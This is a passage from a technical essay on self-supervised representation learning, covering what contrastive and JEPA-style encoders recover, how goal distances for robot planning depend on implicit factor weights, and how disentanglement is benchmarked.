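An encoder trained in practice need not reach the theoretical optimum. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured what ordinary training discards. They trained encoders on about 125,000 photographs from 100 categories, froze them, and fitted linear classifiers to name the object and to tell whether a picture was upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A standard contrastive encoder scored 81.0 percent on objects and 61.1 percent on rotation. Adding random rotation to the augmentations lowered the rotation score to 43.3 percent, where guessing would give 25, and the object score to 79.4.

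They also tried rotating both views by the same angle. Rotation then counts as content, so an ideal encoder would keep it, but the score rose only to 45.5 percent. A linear classifier may fail to undo the arbitrary recoding that the theorem allows, or training may have stopped short of the optimum. Either way, knowing which factors differ between paired views was not enough to predict what a simple classifier could read from the encoding.

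Xiao and colleagues propose an encoder with several output heads. One head learns to ignore every augmentation, and each of the others learns to register one augmentation and ignore the rest, so the layers they share must keep information about every augmentation that has its own head. With a separate head for rotation, the encoder scored 65.2 percent on rotation and 80.2 percent on objects. With heads for both colour and rotation, accuracy rose from 36.2 to 44.0 percent on a set of 1,010 species and from 36.7 to 39.6 percent on 200 kinds of bird. The method still requires a list of changes worth registering, and in these experiments cropping, flipping and blurring had no heads of their own.

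Later work found similar conflicts. According to *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022), colour changes help with most categories in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but harm the encoding of flowers. Rotation has the opposite effect. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that shifts in hue and brightness are standard, even though identifying a bird can require knowing its colour and judging the time of day requires knowing the brightness.

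*Feature Dropout* also questions whether invariance fully explains why these augmentations help. If engineers only wanted an encoder to ignore hue, they could convert every picture to greyscale. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) suggests that the augmentations also help because features compete. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a range of colours, so an encoder can match them by colour and learn little about the object. Changing the colours at random blocks this shortcut. An engineer may therefore add colour changes without believing that colour is unimportant, but the encoder will still keep less information about colour for anyone who later needs it.

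### Prediction with a Gaussian target

Video supplies pairs without any need to alter the images. *Joint-embedding predictive architectures*, or JEPAs, which include V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, learn to predict the encoding of one view from the encoding of another, such as a later frame, without reconstructing the pixels. Accurate prediction alone leaves the encoding largely undetermined. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if the prediction error is zero, one can multiply every encoding by any invertible matrix, adjust the predictor to match, and still have zero error. An encoder that outputs position and brightness could become one that outputs their sum and difference, or one that multiplies brightness by a thousand.

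Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun's training method LeJEPA (2025) removes much of this freedom. It makes the encodings of paired views agree while pushing the distribution of all encodings towards a standard bell curve in every direction, which also prevents collapse. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (May 2026) that this can be enough to recover the factors up to a rotation.

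They assume that the factors $z$ are independent and follow standard bell curves, and that the factors in the second view are

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a factor's values in the two views, and it is the same for all factors. The encoder has as many outputs as there are factors. If $h(z)$ is its output for the scene $z$, ideal LeJEPA training minimises $\mathbb{E}\lVert h(z')-h(z)\rVert^2$ while keeping $h(z)$ exactly standard Gaussian. The proof has four steps.

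1. Each output has variance one, so its average squared difference between views is 2 minus twice its correlation between views. Making the views agree therefore means making that correlation as high as possible.
2. Any output is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Hermite polynomials, a standard family for Gaussian variables, make these parts uncorrelated with one another. Let $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ be their shares of the variance, which add up to one.
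3. The curved parts persist less from one view to the next. For a single factor, the expected value of $z'^2-1$ given $z$ is $\rho^2(z^2-1)$, so the quadratic part has a correlation of only $\rho^2$. The part of degree $k$ has a correlation of $\rho^k$. The output's total correlation is $w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots$, which reaches its maximum of $\rho$ only if $w_1 = 1$.
4. Every output of an optimal encoder is therefore linear in the factors, so $h(z) = Qz$ for some matrix $Q$. Because the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, $Q$ must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

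If $\rho$ is 0.9, for example, a linear output has a correlation of 0.9. An output with a fifth of its variance in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.882, so training would favour the linear one.

When the factors follow standard bell curves, the scrambling map in the 2019 proof is a rotation. LeJEPA's theorem rules out every curved mixing but not rotations, so the ambiguity used in the 2019 proof remains. A rotated encoding loses no information and preserves straight-line distances, which will matter for measuring distance to a goal.

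### Why the factors must be Gaussian and equally persistent

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. In their class of worlds, where the factors are independent, keep the same distribution in both views and change by additive noise, only Gaussian factors guarantee a linear encoding. This applies when the rule asks only for white outputs. For any distribution, the function of a factor that persists best always rises or always falls, but it need not be a straight line. Under continuous random motion, this function $\varphi$ satisfies

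$$\varphi'' + (\log q)'\,\varphi' = -\lambda\varphi,$$

where $q$ is the factor's probability density and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the correlation decays. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, $\varphi(z) = az+b$, then $\varphi''$ is zero and

$$(\log q)' = -\lambda\,(z + b/a).$$

The logarithm of the density is therefore a downward parabola, which makes the density a bell curve.

Suppose instead that the cube wanders at random along the groove and is equally likely to be anywhere. With the position $p$ measured as a fraction of the groove's length, the function that persists best is $\cos(\pi p)$, up to scale. Moving the cube 10 centimetres across the middle changes $\cos(\pi p)$ by 0.31, but moving it 10 centimetres inward from one end changes it by only 0.05.

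Linear ICA fails for Gaussian factors because it seeks the individual axes, whereas LeJEPA's theorem promises only a linear encoding.

The requirement that all factors persist equally is just as important. In the earlier example, the slow cube and the flickering lamp have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 between frames. The quadratic function of the cube's position has a correlation of 0.81, and even the sixth-degree one has 0.53, so all of them persist better than the lamp. If an encoder's two outputs only had to be white, it would do best by encoding the cube's position and its squared distance from the middle, ignoring the lamp. LeJEPA's Gaussian target excludes that solution, because one output would determine the other, but the theorem does not establish which encoder would be best instead.

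### A simulated arm and an encoder with too few outputs

Klindt and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data that met its assumptions. They measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear prediction explains, which is 1 for a perfect prediction. $R^2$ stayed above 0.999 with up to 2,048 factors.

They then trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution and paired the images according to the formula for $z'$, $R^2$ reached 0.95. With pairs taken from 10,000 recorded episodes of a trained controller moving the arm, a linear function of the joint angles never explained more than half of the variance in the encoding.

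How well the angles could be predicted from the encoding depended on the spacing between frames. With frames eight steps apart, $R^2$ was 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other. With consecutive frames, it was 0.71 for one and −0.03 for the other, which is no better than guessing the average angle. The encoder lost the joint whose angle persisted slightly less, as in the lamp example. But the recordings also violated other assumptions, because the angles were non-Gaussian and wrapped around at the joint limits, so the test does not show which violation caused the loss. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with movements that resemble a random walk. Both tests used the same arm and training method, so the way someone moves the arm while recording can affect which joints the encoder represents.

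Klindt and colleagues also tried encoders with fewer outputs than there were factors. With eight factors and $M$ outputs, the encoder recovered about $M$ factors well and the rest poorly. They leave open why some factors are recovered and not others. Under their assumptions, the training objective cannot determine this, because any $M$ perpendicular directions give the same minimum loss. The choice must depend on something else, such as the network's design or its random starting values. An encoder can therefore discard a factor that nobody designated as a nuisance.

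### SplitJEPA

Training on pairs of images that share content but differ in style discards whatever differs within a pair. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes keeping that information in a separate part of the encoding. The aim is for a robot pushing a cube to act the same way when the camera shifts or the lights dim, while information about the camera and lights remains available for other uses. The encoder has an invariant block for the factors $z_H$ that matched images share, and a variant block for the factors $z_L$ that may differ.

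Observations alone do not determine this split. Let $z_H$ be the cube's position and $z_L$ the lamp's brightness, and define a new pair of factors by

$$\tilde z_H = z_H + z_L^2, \qquad \tilde z_L = z_L.$$

The scenes $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ have the cube in the same place under different lighting. In the new factors they become $(3, 1)$ and $(6, 2)$, so the coordinate that should stay fixed changes from 3 to 6. No information is lost, since subtracting the square of the second number from the first recovers the original 2 in both cases. A mixing function that does this subtraction before forming the image would produce the same images. Unlike the 2019 scrambling, this map changes the distribution of the factors, which is allowed as long as no distribution has been assumed.

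Prediction removes part of the ambiguity. If the factors are Gaussian and equally persistent, LeJEPA's theorem excludes the squared term and leaves only a rotation. But a rotation can still mix the two blocks. With one factor in each, the invariant block outputs

$$r_H = z_H\cos\theta + z_L\sin\theta$$

for some unknown angle $\theta$. At 45 degrees, the scenes $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ give 2.12 and 2.83.

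Matched pairs determine the angle. The program receives pairs of images that share $z_H$ but differ in $z_L$, and requires the invariant block to be the same for both images in a pair. A change of $\Delta$ in the lamp changes $r_H$ by $\Delta\sin\theta$, so $\sin\theta$ must be zero, and $r_H$ depends only on the cube. With more factors, the same requirement removes the lamp's influence from the invariant block. Because a rotation keeps directions perpendicular, this also removes the cube's influence from the variant block. The requirement does not determine the axes within each block.

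Together, the matched pairs must vary every direction in $z_L$, though one set of pairs may vary the camera angle and another the lighting. If the two always changed together in a fixed proportion, some combination of them would never change, and the encoder could treat that combination as part of the invariant content. Directions that vary only slightly provide weaker evidence when the agreement is imperfect.

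Hua and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four factors in each block. They trained one predictive encoder per run and used the pairs only to choose the rotation afterwards. A linear readout recovered all eight factors together almost perfectly with every rotation ($R^2$ of about 0.998), but the individual blocks varied much more between rotations. Leakage here measures how much the varying factors influence the invariant block.

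| Pairs used to choose the rotation | $R^2$, invariant block | $R^2$, variant block | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LeJEPA) | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.329 |
| Shuffled | 0.713 | 0.710 | 1.060 |
| Correctly matched (SplitJEPA) | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The encoder was already fairly close to the true split before it had any pairs. A random rotation would give an $R^2$ of about 0.5, so something in the set-up, perhaps the mildness of the artificial mixing, favoured the true split. Shuffled pairs gave a worse result than no pairs, because they imposed a rotation based on accidental matches.

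Hua and colleagues then trained controllers to imitate successful recordings of two simulated tasks, pushing a cube and picking one up. Some matched pairs showed the same moment from two cameras, and others came from different recordings of the same task. With the usual camera view, a controller working from raw images pushed the cube to within 10 centimetres of its target in 98 percent of trials. Success rates were much lower after the camera moved.

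| Input to the controller | Pushing, camera moved | Picking up, camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| R3M, an existing encoder for robots | 48.0 | 14.3 |
| LeJEPA | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| SplitJEPA, invariant block | 71.5 | 30.3 |
| SplitJEPA, both blocks | 75.3 | 27.7 |

When Hua and colleagues removed the agreement requirement, success at pushing fell sharply with a moved camera but stayed high with the usual one. The matched pairs therefore account for much of the gain. Controllers did about as well with both blocks as with the invariant block alone, so discarding the camera information does not seem to have been necessary.

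Hua and colleagues write that the guarantee is "relative to the specified correspondence", meaning it depends on the pairs. Their example is a camera movement, which is irrelevant for recognising an object but relevant for working out the viewpoint. If someone matched images by lighting instead, the lamp would belong in the invariant block and the cube in the variant one.

### Other spaces, individual factors and actions

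*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the Gaussian is special only among factors that vary along straight lines. A camera direction is a point on a sphere, and a pair of joint angles that can each turn full circle is a point on a torus, the surface of a ring. Similar guarantees hold for spheres and some tori if the target distribution for the encodings has the same shape as the space of factors. In tests with images of a rotated object, a linear readout recovered the camera direction with an $R^2$ of 0.998 under a spherical target and 0.669 under a Gaussian one. For a two-joint arm, the toroidal target gave 0.996 in five of ten runs and about 0.60 on average in the other five, compared with 0.493 for the Gaussian target. The paper concludes that a Gaussian target is "not geometrically neutral", and that choosing a target for an unknown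 world means choosing an inductive bias.

Recovering individual factors requires resolving the rotation that LeJEPA leaves undetermined. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) point out in *DSReg* that no test based only on the distribution of the encodings can do this. They instead use which observed variables each factor affects. If no two factors affect exactly the same set, and their effects do not cancel in special ways, the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every factor up to order and sign.

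The lamp and the cube can satisfy this condition, although they failed the sparsity condition of Matthes and colleagues. Suppose the lamp affects 1,000 pixels and the cube, as it slides, affects 300 of them, which makes 1,300 dependencies. If the two coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, each affects all 1,000 pixels, which makes 2,000. Minimizing the count therefore selects the coordinates that match the cube and the lamp. Zheng and colleagues recovered individual factors from simulated and rendered images in this way, but they have not tried the method on a physical robot. This condition, like the others about which pixels a factor changes, depends on how the camera records the scene.

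*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) uses a robot's actions to separate the factors. It assumes that each factor depends on the previous state and the action, with its own independent noise. If $2d+1$ actions change the behaviour of the $d$ factors in sufficiently different ways, an encoder that predicts well and preserves enough information recovers the factors, though possibly in a different order and with each one transformed separately. The action plays the role of the side variable in the earlier theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, which also requires $2d+1$ values of that variable.

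In artificial data, the average correlation between learned coordinates and true factors rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty. Liu and colleagues also tested existing models in simulated control tasks, and in one task a nonlinear readout from an older model's encoding recovered the state with an $R^2$ of 0.989, although the encoding's individual coordinates had an average correlation of only 0.485 with the true factors. An encoding can therefore preserve the state without separating its factors, in practice as well as in theory. For the two factors at the table, the theorem requires five actions with sufficiently different effects on both the cube and the lamp. An arm that could not reach the dimmer would not meet this condition, no matter how many ways it could push the cube.

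## Why a goal distance needs weights as well as factors

Suppose one of these methods works, and an encoder outputs the cube's position and the lamp's brightness as two separate numbers, without error. A planner can then check whether a scene matches the goal photograph. But if the cube is out of place in one scene and the lamp has the wrong brightness in another, the planner also needs weights to decide which scene is closer to the goal. The weights set how much a centimetre of error in position counts relative to a unit of error in brightness.

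A meter on the table measures the light in lux, the standard unit of illumination. In state A, the cube is 5 centimetres from the mark and the light is right. In state B, the cube is on the mark and the light is off by 200 lux. A weighted distance combines the position error $\Delta p$ and the brightness error $\Delta b$:

$$d^2 = w_p(\Delta p)^2 + w_b(\Delta b)^2.$$

Scaling both weights equally doesn't change the ranking, so only their ratio matters. Let $k = \sqrt{w_p/w_b}$, the number of lux that count as much as one centimetre. A's error is equivalent to $5k$ lux and B's is 200 lux, so A is closer to the goal if $k$ is below 40, and B is closer if $k$ is above 40. Two encoders that both recover the two factors perfectly could have $k$ values of 20 and 100, and would then rank A and B in opposite orders.

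Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, that two distances of this quadratic kind agree on every ranking only if one is a multiple of the other. Their proof constructs a pair of errors that the two distances rank differently. Errors of 200 lux and 5 centimetres are such a pair for exchange rates of 20 and 100 lux per centimetre, because their ratio, 40, falls between the two rates.

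### When the weights matter

If the arm can reproduce the photograph exactly and the planner looks far enough ahead, the weights don't affect where the arm ends up, because any two positive weights give a distance of zero at the goal and more than zero everywhere else. The weights matter when the planner has to accept a partial match because the dimmer is stuck, time is short, or the search covers too few movements for the arm to both push the cube and turn the dimmer.

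The goal distance is invariant to a factor when that factor's weight is zero. If $w_b = 0$, turning the dimmer does not reduce the distance, even if the arm can easily reach it. A tiny positive weight has nearly the same effect in practice, because small errors in the predicted position of the cube change the distance more than the lamp can.

An encoding can contain a factor and still give it almost no weight in the goal distance. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) defines the *metric leverage* of a direction as its average contribution to the squared distance between two random encodings. It proves that a decoder can recover the state exactly even if the directions that carry it have arbitrarily little leverage. For example, an encoder might output position in centimetres and a lamp's brightness in lux divided by a million. A readout trained on labelled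 photographs would multiply by a million and recover the brightness exactly, but brightness would barely affect the planner's choices. Good readout scores are therefore no evidence that the weights are right. Accurate prediction is no evidence either, because a model can predict well and still put the candidate actions in the wrong order, as *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) points out.

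### Weights from whitening

Shrinking the encodings lowers the prediction loss. *Social-JEPA* gives a bound under which halving every encoding and adjusting the predictor to match cuts the squared error to a quarter. LeWorldModel removes this incentive by requiring the encodings to have equal spread in every direction, which also sets the weights in the goal distance.

Lemma 1 of Kang and colleagues gives the weights for an encoder that is linear, apart from a constant shift, and has as many outputs as there are factors. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the true state $x$ in the training data, and the encodings have variance $s$ in every direction and no correlations, then the squared distance to a goal state $x_g$ is

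$$s\,(x-x_g)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-x_g).$$

The distance divides each error by the factor's usual variation. It agrees with the task's quadratic cost for all errors only if that cost's weight matrix is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$.

The lemma applies directly to the cube and the lamp, although the example is not from the paper. Suppose the two factors were uncorrelated in training and the cube's position had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. With $s = 1$, state A has a distance of $5/10 = 0.5$. The distance of state B depends on how much the light varied during recording.

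| Standard deviation of the light in training | One centimetre counts as | Distance of A | Distance of B | Closer to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 20 lux | 0.5 | 1.0 | A |
| 400 lux | 40 lux | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 1,000 lux | 100 lux | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |

The scene, the goal photograph and the two candidate states are the same in every row. If the developers had recorded more sessions in which the lamp varied widely, the planner would give the lamp less weight, whether or not anyone intended it.

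Correlations in the training data also affect the distance. Suppose brightness tended to rise as the cube moved right, with a correlation of 0.8. A state that is too far right and too bright, each by one standard deviation, is then at a distance of 1.05 from the goal. If it is too far right and too dim by the same amounts, the distance is 3.16. Without the correlation, both distances would be 1.41. The unusual combination of errors therefore counts three times as much as the common one, whether or not it is worse for the operator.

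Kang and colleagues also show that training can produce this geometry. They consider linear encoders and Gaussian data, with a loss that combines prediction error and a penalty for unequal spread. As the random noise in the system's movements shrinks, the best encoder approaches the whitened one and its prediction error goes to zero. They then construct control problems in which the reachable states form a ball and the goal lies outside it. The planner has to pick the point of the ball nearest the goal, and the nearest point under the whitened distance differs from the best point under the task's own cost. The excess cost stays above a fixed positive amount however good the predictions become.

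A small experiment with a nonlinear encoder gave the same result. When Kang and colleagues reduced the noise by a factor of 30, predictions improved substantially, but the excess cost stayed near 0.16 on their normalised scale. This agrees closely with the inverse-covariance formula's value of 0.1607, though the system was two-dimensional and designed to expose the problem.

The lemma doesn't extend to every nonlinear encoder. Kang and colleagues describe a map that rotates each point of a round Gaussian cloud by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. This map leaves the cloud's distribution the same but changes the distances between nearby points. A Gaussian cloud of encodings therefore doesn't determine the weights by itself.

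Their proposed remedy lets training determine how much variance each coordinate gets, up to a fixed ratio between the largest and the smallest. It improved planning in all four simulated tasks they tried. In their linear model, the extra variance goes to whatever changes most predictably relative to its overall variation. In the table example, if the permitted ratio is two and the cube moves more predictably than the lamp changes, their formula doubles the cube's squared weight relative to the lamp's. A and B then tie when the light has a standard deviation of about 283 lux instead of 400. The ranking still depends on the training data, but the lamp now counts for less because its flicker makes it less predictable.

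### Weights from recorded behaviour

An engineer who has the true state in a simulator can also set the weights explicitly. Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, train an encoder so that distances between encodings follow a weighted distance between recorded states. Let $g$ be the weights they use and $g^0$ the weights that the task calls for, each set adding up to one. They prove that the state the planner picks is worse than the best candidate, in squared distance under $g^0$, by at most

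$$\text{alignment error} + \text{prediction error} + R^2\,\lVert g-g^0\rVert_1,$$

where $R$ is the largest error in any one variable among the candidates. The first term vanishes if distances between encodings match the chosen state distance perfectly, and the second if the predictor is perfect. The third remains. If the planner gives the cube and the lamp equal weights and the operator cares only about the cube, it equals $R^2$.

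This is an upper bound, so it does not show whether wrong weights do damage in a given case. Kang and colleagues' construction is stronger evidence on that point. Both papers take the correct weights as given, and the mathematics cannot supply them.

Hu and colleagues estimate the weights from behaviour. They train a network to infer a robot's action from the changes in each state variable, and they penalise it for relying on too many variables. A variable keeps a high weight if its changes help to reveal the action. They apply the weights after standardising the variables, and standardising again would undo the weighting. Across five simulated tasks, the learned weights raised planning success by an average of only about one percentage point over equal weights, so the choice of weights was not the main obstacle in those tasks.

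At the table, this method would push the lamp's weight towards zero if the recordings showed an arm that moved the cube and never touched the dimmer. A low weight makes sense if the operator wants more of the same, but not if they want the light changed. The weights also depend on the strength of the penalty. In a task with two cubes, one version of the method gave a weight of 0.94 to a horizontal coordinate of the first cube and 0.88 to the height of the gripper. With a penalty ten times as strong, the weights were 0.51 and 0.68, so the gripper's height now had the larger weight.

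Mylonas and Spyropoulos instead get their information from successful routes. Their network learns to place later observations on a route closer to the goal than earlier ones. This requires no list of state variables, but somebody has to define what counts as reaching the goal.

### What the planning theorem assumes

Klindt and colleagues prove a result that seems to make all this unnecessary. Under the conditions of their recovery theorem, the encoder outputs a rotated or reflected copy $Qz$ of the true factors $z$. Their planning theorem adds a condition on the cost $\ell$ of being in a state and taking an action $a$, and on the cost $\ell_T$ of the final state:

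$$\ell(Rz,a)=\ell(z,a), \qquad \ell_T(Rz)=\ell_T(z) \qquad \text{for every rotation or reflection } R.$$

If this holds, planning with the learned encodings gives the same best plan, at the same cost, as planning with the true factors. Any sequence of actions takes the encodings through the same states as the true factors, only rotated by $Q$. Rotation doesn't affect the cost, so each sequence has the same cost in both descriptions, and the lowest-cost sequence is the same. For a goal image, the state and the goal rotate together, so $\lVert Qz - Qz^*\rVert = \lVert z - z^*\rVert$.

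The condition also assumes that all factors matter equally, although this is a calculation from the condition and not part of the published theorem. A quarter turn exchanges the two factors, apart from a sign, so a goal distance that no rotation changes must count one unit of lamp error as much as one unit of cube error. If the squared distance has the form $(z-z^*)^{\top}W(z-z^*)$, then $W$ must satisfy $R^{\top}WR = W$ for every rotation $R$, which is true only if $W$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

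The factors also have to matter equally in particular units. Klindt and colleagues assume that each factor has a variance of one, so a unit is one standard deviation in the training data. If the standard deviations are 10 centimetres and 200 lux, the cost must treat a centimetre as equivalent to 20 lux. If they are 10 centimetres and 1,000 lux, a centimetre must be equivalent to 100 lux. Under the theorem, both planners are optimal for their own costs, but the first prefers state A and the second prefers state B. Neither cost fits an operator who doesn't care how bright the lamp is.

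Klindt and colleagues tested the planning result on the simulated two-joint arm. For 30 random start-goal pairs, a straight line between encodings from the Gaussian-trained encoder corresponded to a path about as short as the straight line between the true joint angles. This supports the theorem, but the test counts both joints equally, so it does not cover tasks where one joint matters more.

Unequal weights also bring back the rotation, which is harmless as long as the weights are equal. Suppose an engineer believes that the first learned coordinate is the cube and gives it a squared weight of 4, against 1 for the second. If the encoding is in fact rotated by 45 degrees, the cost in terms of the true errors $u$ (cube) and $v$ (lamp), in standard deviations, is

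$$2.5u^2 + 3uv + 2.5v^2.$$

The cost function ends up weighting the cube and the lamp equally. It also has a cross term the engineer did not intend, so the penalty for being too far right and too bright is four times the penalty for being too far right and too dim. Klindt and colleagues note in their appendix that weights specified in the learned coordinates "silently" correspond to other weights on the true factors. The resulting plan is the best one for the cost function the engineer wrote, but not for the one he intended. He could correct the cost function with a few photographs labelled with the cube's position, since a linear fit would show which direction in the encoding represents that position.

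### Distances measured through a decoder

The best reply to the weighting argument is that distances may be identifiable even when coordinates are not. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, prove this for models with a *decoder* $f$, a function that turns latents back into images. They measure a path $\gamma$ between two latents by the length of the corresponding path through the space of images,

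$$\int \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t)) \right\rVert dt,$$

and define the distance as the length of the shortest such path. According to their theorem, two models that generate the same distribution of images give the same distance between the same two images.

The two models agree on this distance because each path in one has a partner in the other that passes through the same images. The scrambled coordinates of the 2019 proof therefore don't affect it. One model may describe a photograph as $(84, 50)$ and the other as $(76, 76)$, but both decode it to the same picture, and the distance is measured through the same pictures along the way. The theorem needs no labels, pairs or sessions, but it does require smooth decoders that never turn two different latents into one image and that can all produce the same set of images. Syrota and colleagues also prove that straight-line distances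 between latents can match these distances only if the surface formed by the possible images is flat.

Their experiments support the idea. They trained 30 models from different random starts and measured distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. For handwritten digits and for photographs of faces, the decoder-based distances varied less from model to model than the straight-line ones. But the decoder-based distances are slower to compute, because each requires a search for the shortest path. A JEPA also has no decoder, so a robot's planner would need one trained separately to use these distances.

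*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) links neighbouring training encodings into a network and measures the shortest route through it, which requires no decoder. This method helps a planner find its way around a wall. In a simulated task with two rooms, it raised success for the most distant goals from 27 to 95 percent. But the encoder's own distances determine which encodings are neighbours, so the weights implicit in those distances still affect the result.

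### The distance inherits a metric on pixels

A decoder-based distance does fix an exchange rate between the cube and the lamp. In the earlier model of the table, where each pixel value is $b\,r_k(p)$ and the cube looks the same everywhere, a small change in the scene has the squared length

$$S\,(db)^2 + b^2\,T\,(dp)^2, \qquad S=\sum_k r_k^2,\quad T=\sum_k (r_k')^2.$$

This calculation is for the table and is not a result from Syrota and colleagues. It gives the cube half as much weight when the lamp is at half brightness, because the same slide changes the pixels half as much. The shortest path between two positions of the cube dims the lamp partway, because sliding the cube adds less distance in dim light. An operator who wants the cube on the mark would be unlikely to choose these weights.

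The sums $S$ and $T$ also count every pixel equally, which is a choice. Suppose a strip around the groove covers 5 percent of the frame. Along the direct path, let A's error have a squared length of 1, all inside the strip, and B's a squared length of 4, spread evenly over the frame, so A is closer. If an engineer gives the pixels in the strip ten times the weight, A's figure becomes 10 and B's becomes $0.2 \times 10 + 3.8 = 5.8$, so B is closer. The theorem holds for either set of pixel weights, and under each set, every model that fits the images would rank A and B the same way.

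Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of metric on the observations directly affects the distances. They argue that most data come with units of measurement, which make a suitable metric much easier to pick, and that stating the choice openly makes an analysis more transparent. An openly stated choice is better than weights that nobody knows about. Units help less with photographs, because pixels have the same unit inside and outside the strip. *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces* (2020) treats the freedom to choose a metric as useful, since the metric can express knowledge about the subject, but warns that an analyst could manipulate findings by changing it.

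Distances between images usually weight every pixel equally. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) argues that such distances match human perception poorly and are very sensitive to changes people can't see. Using a trained classifier's features instead of pixels doesn't solve the problem, because the distance then inherits that network's weaknesses and whatever weights its training produced.

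*Pulling back information geometry* (2021) offers a less arbitrary metric. It compares the probability distributions that a decoder assigns to images, using the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how easily data could distinguish two nearby distributions. If every pixel has Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the metric divides each pixel's change by its noise level. Doubling the blue channel doubles both the change and the noise, so the distance stays the same and nobody has to choose pixel weights by hand.

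Once someone has adopted this rule, the data can determine the exchange rate, just as they determine the standard deviations used in whitening. But the rule weights a change by how easily the camera detects it. As with raw pixel differences, the lamp would count heavily even for an operator who gave it no thought, and wiping a smudge off the part of the lens that faces the groove would increase the cube's weight. Syrota and colleagues note that identifiability is not enough. A distance that equals zero for identical latents and one for all others is perfectly identifiable but useless to a planner.

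## Experiments on data whose true factors are known

The theorems describe what ideal training would recover from unlimited data. To find out what real training recovers, an experimenter needs images whose factors are known. Most such images come from a program that draws each picture from a list of settings, such as an object's shape, size and colour. The encoder trains on the pictures alone, and the experimenter then compares its output with the settings.

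### A study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues published a large study of this kind in 2019, in the same paper as their theorem. All six methods they compared are variants of the variational autoencoder, whose encoder describes each image by a small bell-shaped cloud of latent values instead of a single point. It outputs a centre and a width for every latent, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from a random point in the cloud. One well-known variant, the β-VAE, maximises

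$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big)\Big],$$

where $q(z\mid x)$ is the cloud for the image $x$, and $p(z)$ is a standard bell curve in every direction. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises clouds that differ from $p(z)$. Very narrow clouds differ from it a great deal, so the penalty limits how precisely the latents can describe an image. With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary variational autoencoder. The developers of the β-VAE raised $\beta$ above 1 in the hope that a tighter limit would encourage the encoder to separate the factors. Of the other five methods, one relaxes the limit gradually so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time, and four penalise dependence or correlation between the latents.

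Every method has a strength setting like $\beta$. Locatello and colleagues tried six strengths for each of six methods and 50 random starts per strength, which makes 1,800 models for each data set. They trained 12,600 models on seven data sets in 2019, and an eighth data set in the 2020 journal version brought the total to 14,400. Most of the images were simple drawings, such as white shapes on a black background or a coloured object in a plain room. The eighth data set contains photographs of a real robot arm.

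With few exceptions, the penalties worked as intended, and random points from the clouds had largely uncorrelated coordinates. But people normally use the centres of the clouds as the encoding, and Locatello and colleagues found that for several methods, the coordinates of the centres became more correlated as the penalty grew. A method could therefore meet its training goal without giving users uncorrelated coordinates.

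### Two disentanglement scores

To compare thousands of models, one needs a number for how well each separates the factors. The *mutual information gap*, or MIG, looks at one factor at a time. Mutual information, $I(v;z)$, measures how much knowing a coordinate $v$ reduces the uncertainty about a factor $z$, and the entropy $H(z)$ is the total uncertainty about that factor. For each of the $K$ factors, one finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about it and takes the difference between them:

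$$\text{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(z_k)}\Big(I(v_{j_k};z_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k} I(v_j;z_k)\Big),$$

where $v_{j_k}$ is the most informative coordinate for factor $k$.

Suppose the cube has two positions and the lamp two brightness settings, each written as 0 and 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each factor then has an entropy of one bit. If an encoder outputs position and brightness separately, one coordinate carries a full bit about the cube and the other carries none. The same is true for the lamp, so the MIG is 1. If the encoder instead outputs their sum and difference, each coordinate determines the cube's position half the time and leaves it undetermined otherwise. Each coordinate therefore carries half a bit about the cube, and likewise half a bit about the lamp. The gap is zero for both factors, so the MIG is 0, the lowest possible score, even though the encoder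 has lost no information.

The score also depends on which settings count as the true factors. If the drawing program had used the sum and difference of position and brightness as its settings, the encoder that outputs position and brightness would score 0 on the same pictures. A benchmark of this kind tests whether an encoder's axes match the ones the programmer chose, which are usually sensible but are not determined by the pictures.

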